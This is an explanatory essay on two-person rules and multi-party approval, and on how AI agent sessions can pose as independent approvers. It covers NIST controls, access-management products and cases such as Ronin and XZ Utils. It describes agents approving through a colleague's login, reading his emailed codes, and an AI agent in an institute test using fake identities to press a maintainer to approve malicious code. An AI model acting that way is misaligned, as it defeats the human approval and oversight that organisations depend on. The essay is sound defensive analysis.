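# Requiring approval from separate, accountable people when AI agents do the work

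## What does a two-person rule assume, and why do AI agents break the assumption?

A two-person rule allows an action only if two different authorised people take part. Organisations use it for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo, such as releasing a large payment, deleting a database's backups or changing the software behind a live service. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes security standards, calls it dual authorisation. NIST's glossary entry *dual authorization* requires at least two authorised people to be present and act, and each must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task.

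Multi-party approval generalizes the two-person rule by requiring approval from at least k different people in a named group. A company might require approval from two of its five database administrators, or three of its seven directors. Separation of duties is a broader idea that divides a task so that nobody can carry out all its sensitive steps alone. For example, one clerk enters an invoice and a different clerk pays it. Neither clerk has to look at the other's step, whereas a two-person rule requires both people to take part in the same act.

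AI agents now do much of the work that these rules govern. They are language models that can run commands, edit files, send messages and call other programs. An agent session is one running instance of an agent, with its own context (the instructions and material it works from) and usually its own credentials (the keys or tokens that identify it to other systems). A session's responsible person is the human who directs it and answers for what it does. One person can direct many sessions at once, and a system that counts approvals by account or session may count each session as a different person.

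### What the second person is for

People want a second person for three different reasons, and it helps to keep them apart, because agents do not damage them equally.

One purpose of a two-person rule is to provide a second chance to notice an error. NIST's wording suggests this purpose by requiring that each person be capable of spotting a wrong procedure. Suppose two reviewers each miss one fault in ten, independently of each other. Both will then miss about one fault in a hundred. If the second reviewer looks only where the first has looked, the figure stays close to one in ten, and the second review adds little.

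A two-person rule also means that an insider needs an accomplice. NIST's dual authorisation control, as copied in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, is presented as a way to reduce the risk from insiders, and it advises organisations to consider rotating the duty so that pairs find it harder to collude. The insider might be a bank clerk, or someone at an AI company who tampers with the training of a model. The second person's skill matters less here than in finding errors. Someone with only a vague grasp of the change is easy to deceive, but the insider still has to deceive, persuade or threaten another person, who may refuse and report it. Requiring a second approval also causes delay, which the same guidance tells organisations to weigh where public safety calls for an immediate response.

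The last assumption is that a second person answers for the act. NIST's *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* describes an individual who holds equipment, keys or information as "answerable to proper authority" for their loss or misuse. For approvals, this means an investigator can question a second person after a disaster, and an employer can dismiss them. Knowing this is presumably part of why an approver reads the request. Nobody can dismiss an agent session, even if it leaves a very full record of its reasoning.

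### What the software checks

Software cannot directly check whether two people took part, so it checks accounts instead. A request to approve arrives with a token or a digital signature. The software looks up the account that the token or signature belongs to, then checks that this account is on the list of approvers and is neither the account that proposed the action nor one that has already approved it. Once enough different accounts have approved, the action runs, whether or not a person was involved in any of the approvals.

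For this check to do the work of a two-person rule, some things have to be true outside the software:

- Different accounts belong to different people.
- An account approves only when its owner has decided to approve.
- The owners make up their minds separately.

None of these assumptions was ever quite true. People lend passwords, and an administrator can often create an account for someone who does not exist. Counting accounts was still a tolerable proxy for counting people, because a false approver took nearly as much effort as a real one. An organisation issued an account when it hired somebody. Anyone who wanted a second account had to obtain it, log in, open the request and click, and each step took working time. That time was limited, so the number of active accounts stayed fairly close to the number of people.

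Agents loosen that tie. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe the normal case as an orchestrating agent that hands parts of a task to other agents, each with its own identity and credentials. Two tasks that run on the same model can have different identities and permissions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, sort the holders of authority into layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the orchestrating agent, the sub-agents it starts, and the tools. They argue that a consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably meet all these requirements from end to end.

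Separate credentials for each session let an administrator see which session did what and cut off one session without stopping the rest. But they also give a company more identities per person than it would have if every agent shared one key. Careful identity management therefore weakens an approval rule that counts identities, unless the records also name the person behind each session.

### Ana's three sessions

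Suppose a company requires any destructive change to its customer database to have one proposer and two approvals from other identities. Ana, an engineer there, wants to delete a set of old backups. She opens three agent sessions, each with its own token. She tells the first to write and propose the deletion script, and the other two to review and approve it. The log shows that agent-41 proposed the script and that agent-42 and agent-43 approved it. The software checks that the three identities are different and authorised, then runs the script.

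Ana alone made the decision, although on paper the company had more protection than a two-person rule requires. She needed no accomplice, and if the backups turn out to matter, only she can answer for the approvals. Sessions 42 and 43 are sock-puppet approvers, meaning accounts, keys or agent sessions that appear to be independent approvers but are controlled by someone already counted.

Ana need not mean any harm. She might simply tell her agent to get the change reviewed and put through, and the agent might start the two reviewing sessions without asking her. Zhou and Zhang's ordinary example of agent work is nearly the same, with an assistant that drafts a report, delegates the review and sends out the reviewed result. They observe that delegated review introduces another principal, a term that covers users, agents and services. This is correct as a statement about access control, but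 it also means that the number of principals can rise while the number of people stays at one.

It would be too strong to say that Ana's reviewing sessions are worth nothing. A session with a fresh context may well notice that the script deletes the wrong folder, so some of the second chance survives. How much survives depends on Ana, because she can ignore a session that objects and start another. Say that a session rejects a bad deletion nine times in ten, and that verdicts vary independently from session to session. If Ana runs forty sessions, the chance that at least two approve is

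1 − 0.9⁴⁰ − 40 × 0.1 × 0.9³⁹ ≈ 0.92.

These numbers are invented, and verdicts from copies of one model would hardly be independent. But Ana could improve her chances by rewording her request between attempts. A human colleague she asked forty times would have told someone well before the fortieth request. If the system kept every rejected review and showed it to later reviewers, Ana would lose much of her advantage, but the approval would still not come from a second person.

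The obvious fix is to let only human accounts approve work. This stops the simplest version of the example, and many organisations should probably start there, but two problems remain. An agent can work through a person's own login, so a human account may approve something while its owner is away. Every approval also depends on human attention again, and people now have very little to spare for each piece of work.

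### How much work one person can direct

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's family of AI models, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* gives newer figures from the company's filing for a stock-market listing. Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, and the average daily volume of code per engineer from July through September was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

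All of this is self-reported, and the 45 in particular calls for caution. In June Anthropic gave a multiple of 8 for the second quarter and said even that almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity. The June figure covered code merged by the typical engineer, while the filing gives an average of contributed code, so part of the increase may come from the change in measure. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a "contribution" and that Anthropic concedes no third party has independently verified several of its operating metrics.

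The number of agents at work bears more directly on approvals. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, citing a post by Anthropic, puts it at about 30,000 at any one time in August 2026, counting only research and engineering work on the company's most-used internal platform. Infobae reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. That is between five and six agents per employee, and the ratio among engineers is probably higher because the headcount includes lawyers and salespeople. How many agents a particular person directs, and how many agents take their instructions from other agents, cannot be worked out from this average.

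Employees cannot read everything that so many agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. It estimates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. People also step in less often. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the average number of human interventions in an internal session of Claude Code, its programming agent, had fallen from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

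These figures bear on how many identities can act on one person's instructions. That person's attention no longer limits the number, though it still limits how much they can read and understand. This matters for approval checks because they count identities. None of the figures shows an Anthropic employee using a second session to approve their own work.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, drawing on the study by Wilmers and colleagues, reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, including approvals. Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they merge, and describes human code review as a new bottleneck. Where human approval is the slow step, handing it to an agent is the easiest way to go faster, and a team under a deadline could do so without thinking of it as a change to its security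 rules.

### Approvals without a second decision

In Ana's case, one person directs several approvers. The organisation can detect this if it knows who directs each session, because it can then count three sessions with the same responsible person as one approver.

Knowing who is responsible for each session does not help when an agent approves a request without that person's involvement. For example, Ana's colleague Ben might set up an agent to handle his review queue. Ana's session proposes the deletion, and Ben's agent approves it while Ben is in a meeting. The two sessions belong to two people, so a count by responsible person comes to two, but Ben has decided nothing about these backups. If Ana wanted to do something wrong, she would only have to get it past Ben's agent. Ben's accountability is also unclear. He answers for what his agent does because he directs it, yet he can truthfully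 tell an investigator that he never saw the request. Fixing this requires evidence that Ben himself approved this specific deletion.

Two real people can also take part without judging independently. Ben might open and approve the request himself, but do so because Ana is usually right, because she is his manager, or because he has read only the summary her agent wrote, which may be incomplete. Ana still has to involve another human who could refuse, and two people are accountable for the result, but the second chance to notice an error is mostly gone. This failure is much older than AI agents, though they can make it worse by producing more changes than Ben can read, each with a fluent explanation. Identity checks will not detect it, because the log correctly identifies both people.

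## How have earlier systems made sure the second approver is a second person?

For nuclear weapons, the US government relies on having two people physically present. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* aims to ensure that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. The Air Force's 2013 regulation is meant to stop a lone individual from performing "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon or critical component, as quoted in *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, an entry on the reference website The President and the Bomb.

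An older Department of Energy order requires two people to be present during every operation that gives access to a nuclear explosive. Both must have technical knowledge, belong to the department's Personnel Assurance Program, and, as in NIST's definition, be able to spot a wrong procedure. The order also bars anyone from being alone in certain areas, which the military calls no-lone zones.

The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes an added physical obstacle in missile silos. The launch keys sit too far apart for one person to turn both within a short interval, so an officer who stole a colleague's key still couldn't use it in time.

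The launch equipment can distinguish two people from one without identifying either, because one person cannot stand at both consoles at once. Two passwords do not show that two people are present, since one person can hold both. Guards can check separately whether both officers are authorised. Being in the room also lets each officer watch the actual operation, whereas someone who approves a request on a screen sees only a description of it.

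Requiring two people does not guarantee two independent judgements, since one officer could threaten the other or both could agree to break the rules. The Department of Defense also restricts who may form a pair. It bars people from two-person teams that could reach a weapon if they have Sigma 14 access, which covers information about how someone might set off a nuclear weapon without authority. Presumably, such a person could do something their partner would not recognise as wrong. All of this comes from rules and official statements of purpose, which are poor evidence of how reliably crews followed the rules.

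### Splitting a key between people

Guarding a cryptographic key this way is harder, because the key is a long number and anyone who sees it can copy it. Banks and other organisations use two protections. Dual control applies the two-person rule to any use of the key. Split knowledge means that no single person knows the whole key. A safe with two locks and the cryptographic key printed on a sheet of paper inside provides dual control, because two people must open it, but not split knowledge, because either of them can then read the sheet.

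If two officers each hold half of a 128-bit key, either of them has only 64 bits left to guess. It is better to give each officer a random number as long as the whole key and have a device combine the two, because neither number alone reveals anything about the key.

That method fails if one officer loses a number. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more forgiving one, which lets a company give shares to five officers so that any three can recover the key. It relies on the fact that three points fix a quadratic curve and two points do not. Take 7 as a toy key, and do all the arithmetic modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The company picks two random coefficients, say 3 and 2, and forms

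f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x² (mod 11).

The five officers receive f(1) = 1, f(2) = 10, f(3) = 1, f(4) = 7 and f(5) = 6. The first three can then recover the key, which is f(0):

f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 3 − 30 + 1 = −26 = 7 (mod 11).

Other groups of three officers use different multipliers. Two officers together learn nothing about the key, because each of the 11 possible keys has exactly one such curve through their two points. Real systems use the same method with far larger numbers.

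The formula needs three correct shares to give 7, but they can come from three officers or from one officer who got hold of three envelopes. Thieves have exploited this gap where one party kept several keys. To ensure that three people take part, the organisation has to give each share to a different officer and stop the officers from storing them together. An AI agent with access to three officers' files could recover the key alone.

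The protection also weakens once the officers combine their shares. Whoever controls the computer that combines them can copy the key and use it alone afterwards, unless the key stays inside hardware that never releases it.

### NIST's two controls

Control AC-3(2) in NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, requires an organisation to "enforce dual authorization" for the privileged commands or other actions that it chooses to list. According to the guidance on myctrl.tools, this means that "two authorized individuals" must approve the action. The catalogue leaves it to each organisation to decide how a computer should establish that the two approvals came from different people.

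NIST added the advice on rotating approvers in a later revision. An older text of the control, which Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces, lacks it. The older text also exempts cases where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response, but the current guidance has dropped that exemption.

Rotation could help a good deal against Ana. Suppose ten colleagues can approve her deletion, and two of them have left their queues to agents that approve nearly everything, as Ben did. Ana could pick those two if she chose her own approvers, but if the system draws two at random, her chance of getting both is 1 in 45. She could cancel and try again, so the system would need to send any resubmitted request to the same approvers. Rotation doesn't help if the pool consists of sessions that Ana directs.

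NIST's control AC-5, as described in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, requires an organisation to identify and document which individuals' duties it needs to separate, then define access permissions to support that separation. As with dual authorisation, the aim is to make a dishonest insider need an accomplice. One of NIST's examples is that the staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. An administrator with both jobs could create a false approver and then delete the evidence.

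The guidance lets organisations divide functions among "different individuals or roles", but dividing them by role doesn't guarantee a second person, because one person can hold two roles. It also warns, in the copy in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, that violations can span several systems. An employee might propose changes through an account in one system and approve them through an account in another, without either system showing anything unusual. Small organisations may not have a second person available. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, guidance for state agencies, recognises that in some agencies a single individual performs all the roles.

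### One request for privileged access

Companies often apply these ideas through privileged access management systems, which grant, approve, limit and record the use of powerful administrator accounts. WashU IT, a university computing department, defines privileged access management as covering both human and non-human identities. The supplier Devolutions calls the approval step "check-out approval" and says that CyberArk, another supplier, calls it "dual control".

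Suppose Ana needs the administrator password for a database server. BeyondTrust's *Request a Password from Password Safe* describes the form she must first fill out, giving a start time, how long she needs access, the type of access and a reason.

The software should then stop Ana from approving her own request. A sample tool from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets approvers request temporary access but doesn't let them approve or reject their own requests. Oracle's *Advanced Access Requests Can't Be Approved by the Requester* extends the ban to requests someone submits for another user. BeyondTrust allows one user to hold both requester and approver roles, so a company using it should check whether its settings prevent that user from filling both roles on the same request.

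Ana's request goes to people the company named in advance. BeyondTrust's *Configure Approvals* describes a group in which any member can approve a request, and the number of approvals required depends on the type of access. Another approver can overturn an approval until the access period starts, but nobody can overturn a refusal. According to Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners*, approvers in its system have 24 hours to respond and must enter a justification.

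If the approvers agree, Ana gets the password for a limited period. Keeper, another supplier, can require her to pass multi-factor authentication first, by giving a second proof of identity such as a code from her phone. It can also restrict the server to one user at a time. When the period ends, the software withdraws her access even if she has not finished.

AWS's sample tool gives auditors the approvers' comments and a log of every action taken during elevated access. Because session recordings may contain personal data, Delinea's *Reporting and Dual Controls* describes an optional second layer of approval, in which another user must enter credentials before anyone can watch a recording.

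In this procedure, the approvers let Ana use an account for a while but don't approve the particular commands she runs. She could get the password to do a routine repair and then delete the backups. The nuclear rules, by contrast, require the second person to stay and watch.

### Whom the products count

Some products instead tie approval to a particular operation. HashiCorp's *Use control groups for authorization* describes this for Vault, which stores passwords and keys, and Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* describes it for a cloud database service. AWS's *Create an approval team* explains how to choose approvers for operations in Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's Intune, which manages a company's devices and apps, holds back a protected change until "a different account" approves it.

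| Product | Who can approve | Approvals needed | Does the requester's own approval count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HashiCorp Vault | Members of chosen identity groups | Set in each policy | Not stated |
| AWS multi-party approval | Invited users from the company's login directory | At least two, from a team of at least three | Not stated |
| Snowflake | Listed users with multi-factor authentication and a validated email address | One to 20, with two as the default | Yes, by default |
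| Microsoft Intune | Members of an approval group | One from a different account | No |

None of this documentation describes a check for one employee with two accounts. Presumably each product would count both accounts if both were on the list of approvers.

Vault comes closest to having a place to record that two logins belong to the same person. HashiCorp's code for Vault's web interface links the request and each authorisation to an "entity", Vault's record of a user or program, which can have several logins attached. If an administrator has attached both of Ana's logins to one entity, Vault has the information needed to recognise a single approver, but it probably lacks that information if each login has its own entity. HashiCorp's guide to control groups gives no rule on self-approval. A design proposal for OpenBao, an open-source offshoot of Vault, includes an explicit setting for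 self-approval, which is switched off in the proposal's example.

Even when every Vault account belongs to a different person, one person's approval can satisfy two requirements. One of HashiCorp's sample policies requires two approvals from managers or team leads and one from a group of "superusers". A single authorisation from someone who is both a manager and a superuser counts towards both requirements, so two people are enough. In SailPoint's identity software, a person with two roles may instead have to approve twice. A forum post, *Duplicate approvals in Access Requests*, describes a request that waits for separate approvals from an employee's manager and the owner of the access profile, although both are the same person. The customer wanted to skip the second approval, which would lose no protection because the same person would give both.

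AWS puts more effort into protecting the list of approvers. A team becomes active only when every invited approver has accepted. After that, any change to the team needs the team's own approval, according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*. An administrator therefore cannot quietly add a second account of their own later, though one who controls the original invitations might include it from the start. When someone requests a protected operation, the approvers have 24 hours to respond, and no response counts as a rejection. In an example from AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, a team of five has a threshold of three, and the operation runs automatically after the third approval. It runs with the requester's permissions, so approval cannot give the requester a power they lacked. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* (2026) lists only four operations covered so far,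 all in AWS's backup service.

Administrators could get around these protections by resetting an approver's credentials, or changing the service through which approvers log in, and then voting as that approver. In February 2026, AWS began to require a one-time code for each vote (AWS, 2026). The system emails six digits to the approver's registered address, and the approver has ten minutes and three attempts to enter them. This makes it harder for an administrator to take over an approver's account, but it doesn't stop an employee who has two accounts and two mailboxes from voting twice.

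Snowflake goes further in restricting approvers to people. It bars service users, which are accounts for programs, from approving anything. It also blocks changes to an approver's account, including a password reset or a new email address, or requires approval for them. Creating or changing a single sign-on connection needs approval too, because the connection determines who can log in as an approver.

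Snowflake requires two approvals by default, but the requester's own approval counts as one of them if the requester is on the list of approvers. Only one other user then has to agree, which is still a two-person rule. However, if an administrator lowers the minimum to one and leaves self-approval on, a requester on the list can approve the request alone. Snowflake recommends requiring at least two approvals in every rule to prevent this.

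After approval, the requester has three days to run the database command, and Snowflake checks that it exactly matches the approved one. A single rejection ends the request, so the requester cannot collect approvals from some reviewers while ignoring another's objection. They could presumably submit a new request.

### What still works when agents act

Protections that limit the action carry over to agents fairly well. Snowflake's check that the command being run matches the approved one works the same way whether a person or an agent submits it, and so do narrow permissions and logs. Time limits carry over less well. Having an administrator password for two hours used to limit Ana to what she could type in that time, but her agents can do far more. A company that lets agents use such access would need to cap the number or size of their actions as well as the time.

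People can easily get round a ban on self-approval by accident. In AWS's system the requester may be an "individual or entity", so Ana's agent could make a request under its own identity and Ana, if she is on the approval team, could approve it under hers. Oracle bans people from approving requests they submitted for someone else, but that would not help if the system checks only which account submitted the request. The system would also have to record that the agent works for Ana.

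AWS and Snowflake block Ana's original method, in which two sessions approve with their own tokens. Snowflake excludes service users, and AWS takes votes through a portal for staff logins. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works with IAM* (2025) states that "an approver is not an IAM principal", the type of identity that programs usually need to hold permissions in Amazon's cloud. An agent could still work through Ben's logged-in browser, and if it also reads his email, it could enter the six-digit code sent there. AWS has since added test approvals. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) presents them as a way to find approvers who have left or stopped responding, but an agent that handles Ben's queue would probably pass such a test more reliably than Ben would.

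Companies can also undo a good rule by making exceptions to it. Keeper's auto-approve setting lets trusted applications and commands run without a notification, authentication prompt or approval. An administrator may have made the exception with a careful colleague in mind, but an agent that can run the permitted command may also be able to skip approval.

All four products in the table depend on the company issuing one approving account per employee. To guard against new accounts, Commvault, which sells backup software, makes new approvers wait 24 hours before they can take part, according to its *Multi-Person Authorization to Minimize Insider Threat*. The delay helps if somebody notices the new name, which is more likely in a company that adds a few approvers a year than in one that creates agent identities every hour. Palo Alto Networks' *Identity security for the AI enterprise*, a sales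 page for the successor to CyberArk's platform, reports 109 machine identities for every human one, based on a survey of 2,930 technology and security leaders. The company has an interest in reporting a large number, and most of those identities may be ordinary programs, but even at a much lower ratio, an account would be weak evidence that a person is behind it.

These products have no equivalent to the distance between launch keys. Software can require two approvals within a few seconds of each other, but one agent with two logins could supply both. An organisation could require its approvers to meet in a room and use separate devices. That would be too slow for routine work, but the delay might be worth it for a handful of irreversible actions a year.

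## How has one person passed for several approvers?

In a Sybil attack, one party joins a system under several identities and the system treats each as a separate participant. Ana's three sessions are a small example. The name comes from a book about a woman said to have multiple personalities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a Microsoft Research paper, introduced it to computer science and shows how little a network can do about false identities when nobody vouches for participants' identities.

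### What Douceur proved

Douceur imagines a network of computers whose only information about each other comes from messages, and one of them has to decide which identities to accept. An identity can be just a number derived from a cryptographic key, and anyone can generate keys. Each honest computer presents one identity, while a dishonest one presents as many as it can. In most other ways the model favours the defender, since every honest message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. A defender who fails under these conditions would be unlikely to do better on a real network.

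If no authority can vouch for them, two strangers can prove directly that they are two people only by doing something one person could not do alone. The launch keys in a missile silo are such a test because they are too far apart for one person to turn both. The equivalent on a network is to give every identity a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve, or a large file to store.

These tests measure resources, so a well-equipped attacker can pass them under several identities. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities (rounded down). For example, if an ordinary laptop can pass the test, someone with forty laptops can pose as forty participants. If the tests happen one after another, a single machine can take each in turn under a new name and present any number of identities.

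Asking accepted members to vouch for newcomers creates other openings. Suppose a newcomer needs q vouchers. An attacker who has already got q false identities accepted can use them to admit as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with only one computer's worth of resources can multiply itself if the honest members test newcomers at different times. It splits the honest members into groups of q and shows each group a different identity. With |C| honest members, the number of identities it can get accepted is

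g = ⌊|C| / q⌋.

With 100 honest members and five vouchers required for each identity, one person could obtain 20 identities, each vouched for by honest members. A system designed to tolerate a third of identities being false could then survive only if no more than one participant in sixty were dishonest.

To avoid these problems, a network would need participants with nearly equal resources who test every identity at the same time. It would also have to require more participants to vouch for an identity than there are dishonest or faulty participants. Douceur argues that no large network could meet these conditions, though this is a judgement about practice, not a proof like the limits above.

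The proofs in *The Sybil Attack* do not cover a system in which a trusted authority gives each participant one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the earlier paper does not explain how the authority should ensure this. In practice, someone has to check participants by hand or in person, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

Douceur also warns that people can rely on an authority without noticing. Some systems told computers apart by their internet addresses, which worked because a central body allocated the addresses. A proposed privacy feature for newer addresses would have made this method less reliable, even though the feature's designers were not changing those systems. An approval rule that counts accounts similarly depends on how the company issues them.

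### Shared credentials

At Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned bank in India, the user accounts belonged to real employees. In February 2018 the bank told India's stock exchanges that it had found about $1.8 billion of fraudulent transactions at one Mumbai branch, and it later raised the figure to around $2 billion. The branch had issued guarantees that let companies linked to two jewellers, Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi, borrow from other banks abroad. It sent the guarantees over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. One employee was supposed to enter each message and another to check it.

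Indian investigators allege that a deputy manager issued the guarantees without authority and that staff had shared SWIFT passwords. If staff did share passwords, one employee could have entered a message under his own name and approved it under a colleague's, and the log would have shown two users. The branch's SWIFT system was not connected to the bank's main ledger, so the guarantees did not appear there, where other staff would have looked for them.

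The bank disclosed the false guarantees and the loss. It is less clear how many people took part. Investigators charged several employees. If some of them knowingly approved false messages, there was a second approver and the rule failed through collusion. Modi and Choksi deny wrongdoing. A London court found in 2021 that Modi had a case to answer, which is not a finding of guilt.

An agent that can use Ben's login is in much the same position as a colleague who knows his password. The main difference is that Ben's employer may have approved the agent's access because it saves time.

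### Common custody and a leftover permission

The Ronin bridge moved cryptocurrency between the Ethereum network and Ronin, the network behind the online game Axie Infinity. Nine computers called validators checked and signed the bridge's transactions, and a withdrawal needed five signatures. On 23 March 2022 an attacker obtained five and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. UPI (2022) reported that the FBI valued the theft at $620 million and attributed it to hackers connected to the North Korean government.

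Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, its account of the theft, the attacker compromised one Sky Mavis employee, then used that access to get into the company's systems and reach the validators. Because all four were in the same place, getting four signatures was not necessarily harder than getting one.

The fifth signature came from a validator run by the Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. In November 2021, the DAO let Sky Mavis sign various transactions on its behalf because Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attacker used it three months later. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says in one place that the attacker hacked all five private keys and in another that the attacker got the DAO's signature through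 Sky Mavis's system, but the bridge would have accepted the signature either way.

A useful measure is the smallest number of independent parties whose keys together reach the threshold. That number was five on paper but two in practice, because Sky Mavis held four keys and needed only one other validator. The leftover permission reduced it to one.

After the theft, Ronin raised the threshold from five signatures to eight. Even if Sky Mavis could still have signed for the DAO, an attacker inside the company would then have needed three more signatures from elsewhere. But the threshold had been lower because some validators kept falling behind the network. Withdrawals could continue with four validators out of action under the old threshold, but with only one out under the new one.

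Ronin also blamed the small number of validators and set out to add more. This would help only if other parties ran them, since Sky Mavis could have run fifty validators and still been a single target. The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user complained that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether. Nobody was watching for large withdrawals. The attacker didn't need the other validators, so their owners had no decision to make.

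Multichain, another service for moving cryptocurrency between networks, seemed to have stronger protection. It used multi-party computation, which lets the holders of key shares sign a transaction without putting the whole key together. This removes the weakness that Shamir's method has when the officers combine their shares. A claimant later argued in court that the user agreement had promised nodes "incapable of one-person control", according to a judgment quoted by Fantom Foundation.

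On 21 May 2023 Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, who goes by the name Zhaojun. His team contacted the node operators, who had lost access to the servers. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, according to the company's statement in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). Someone who controls a cloud account can usually copy, change or shut down the servers in it, so splitting the key between them gave little protection against the account's owner. The whole service also depended on his availability. The Block reported that with Zhaojun in custody, the operators could not sign the transactions needed to fix the service.

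According to Multichain, whose account is summarised in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*, an unknown party moved out about $130 million on 6 and 7 July. The company claimed that Zhaojun's sister moved about another $107 million a few days later to keep it safe.

Later court cases have not settled that question. Fantom Foundation, whose network had used the bridge, won a default judgment in Singapore, a ruling a court can give when a defendant does not contest the claim. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), the Singapore High Court then awarded Fantom about $2.2 million in damages for its own losses. The judge noted that Multichain had admitted on Twitter that its chief executive had full control. But he made no finding on whether the two Multichain companies were involved in the alleged wrongdoing,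 DL News reported. The court ordered Multichain Foundation to be wound up in May 2025, according to ForkLog. The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025) reports that the liquidators were still trying that October to recover stolen funds, including $63 million that a New York court kept frozen.

The evidence for common custody is mainly Multichain's own statement. The admission embarrasses the company, which makes it more believable, but the remaining staff also had a reason to blame someone who had been detained.

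### Invented people

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby and decided who else could change it. In 2022 several accounts complained on the project's public mailing list about slow progress and urged him to share control. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending in useful work for some months. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the power to publish new versions.

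In early 2024 Jia Tan published two versions containing a hidden backdoor, which could have let whoever held a particular key take over affected computers. Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that logins on his machine were slightly slow, traced the delay to the backdoor and disclosed it on 29 March. Most widely used stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the new code, and no confirmed break-ins through the backdoor are known. The main harm was the work of removing it and a considerable loss of trust.

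The messages and the malicious code are public, so anyone can check them. Most people who have studied the case infer that the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation as Jia Tan, based on the accounts' timing and lack of any other history. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the names or how many people were involved.

The accounts in the XZ Utils case gave one real approver the impression that many users wanted the same thing. They didn't cast false votes, because XZ Utils had no rule requiring several approvals. A company that counts its approvers perfectly could still be misled in the same way if Ben approves Ana's request partly because five agents have left favourable comments under it.

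Until recently, a person had to write all those messages and keep the characters consistent, for two years in Jia Tan's case. In July 2026, an AI agent being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used fake identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The maintainer refused, and the institute says its test conditions partly enabled the behaviour.

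### Checks at enrolment

Checking people's identities when they join would have helped most against the invented people. It would have done little at Punjab National Bank, whose users were real employees, or at Ronin, where everyone could have known that Sky Mavis ran four validators. It would not have helped the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, where thieves deceived separate people about what they were signing. But an organisation can't sensibly count approvers until it knows which accounts belong to the same person, and this is easiest to find out at enrolment.

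Identity proofing establishes that an applicant is a particular real person. NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4 (2025), divide it into three steps. First, the organisation collects enough information to pick out one person from everyone it serves. It then checks that the applicant's documents are genuine and that the details match reliable records. Finally, it checks that the applicant is the person the documents describe, for example by comparing their face with a passport photograph. At the strictest of NIST's three levels, a trained staff member does this with the applicant in person and takes a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint or facial image.

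This would make it hard for Ana to enrol as an imaginary colleague called Clara. It wouldn't necessarily stop her from enrolling twice as Ana, since some organisations have good reasons to give one person two accounts. An administrator may need one for email and another for changing servers. To count people, the organisation also needs a single root credential for each person and a record linking all of that person's other accounts, keys and agents to it. When someone loses their root credential, the organisation has to cancel it before the replacement becomes valid, or that person can approve twice.

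*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, proposes something similar for the open internet. A government or some other issuer would give each person at most one credential, which they could use to show a website that they were a real person without revealing who they were. The person would have a different pseudonym on each website, so websites could not track them by comparing records. Within one website the pseudonym would stay the same, which would prevent the person from opening a second account there with the same credential.

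People could still lend or sell their credentials, and if a website accepted several issuers, someone might hold a credential from each. A credential also shows only that a person enrolled, not that the person is at the keyboard now. The proposal allows people to vouch for AI agents acting on their behalf, so a website could tell that an agent had a person behind it and potentially limit how many agents each person could bring.

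*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, applies the idea more directly to agents. It proposes giving each human at most one root credential and binding each agent to a human principal in a way that is visible to other agents and systems. For example, if an agent registers many identities and has them recommend one another, a reputation system that can trace all the recommendations to one principal can disregard them. The same check would trace Ana's sessions to one person.

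Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has been cited as a sign of how many agents one person can run. Security researchers could trace its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or around 88 agents per person. The true ratio may be lower, since the researchers may have missed some people.

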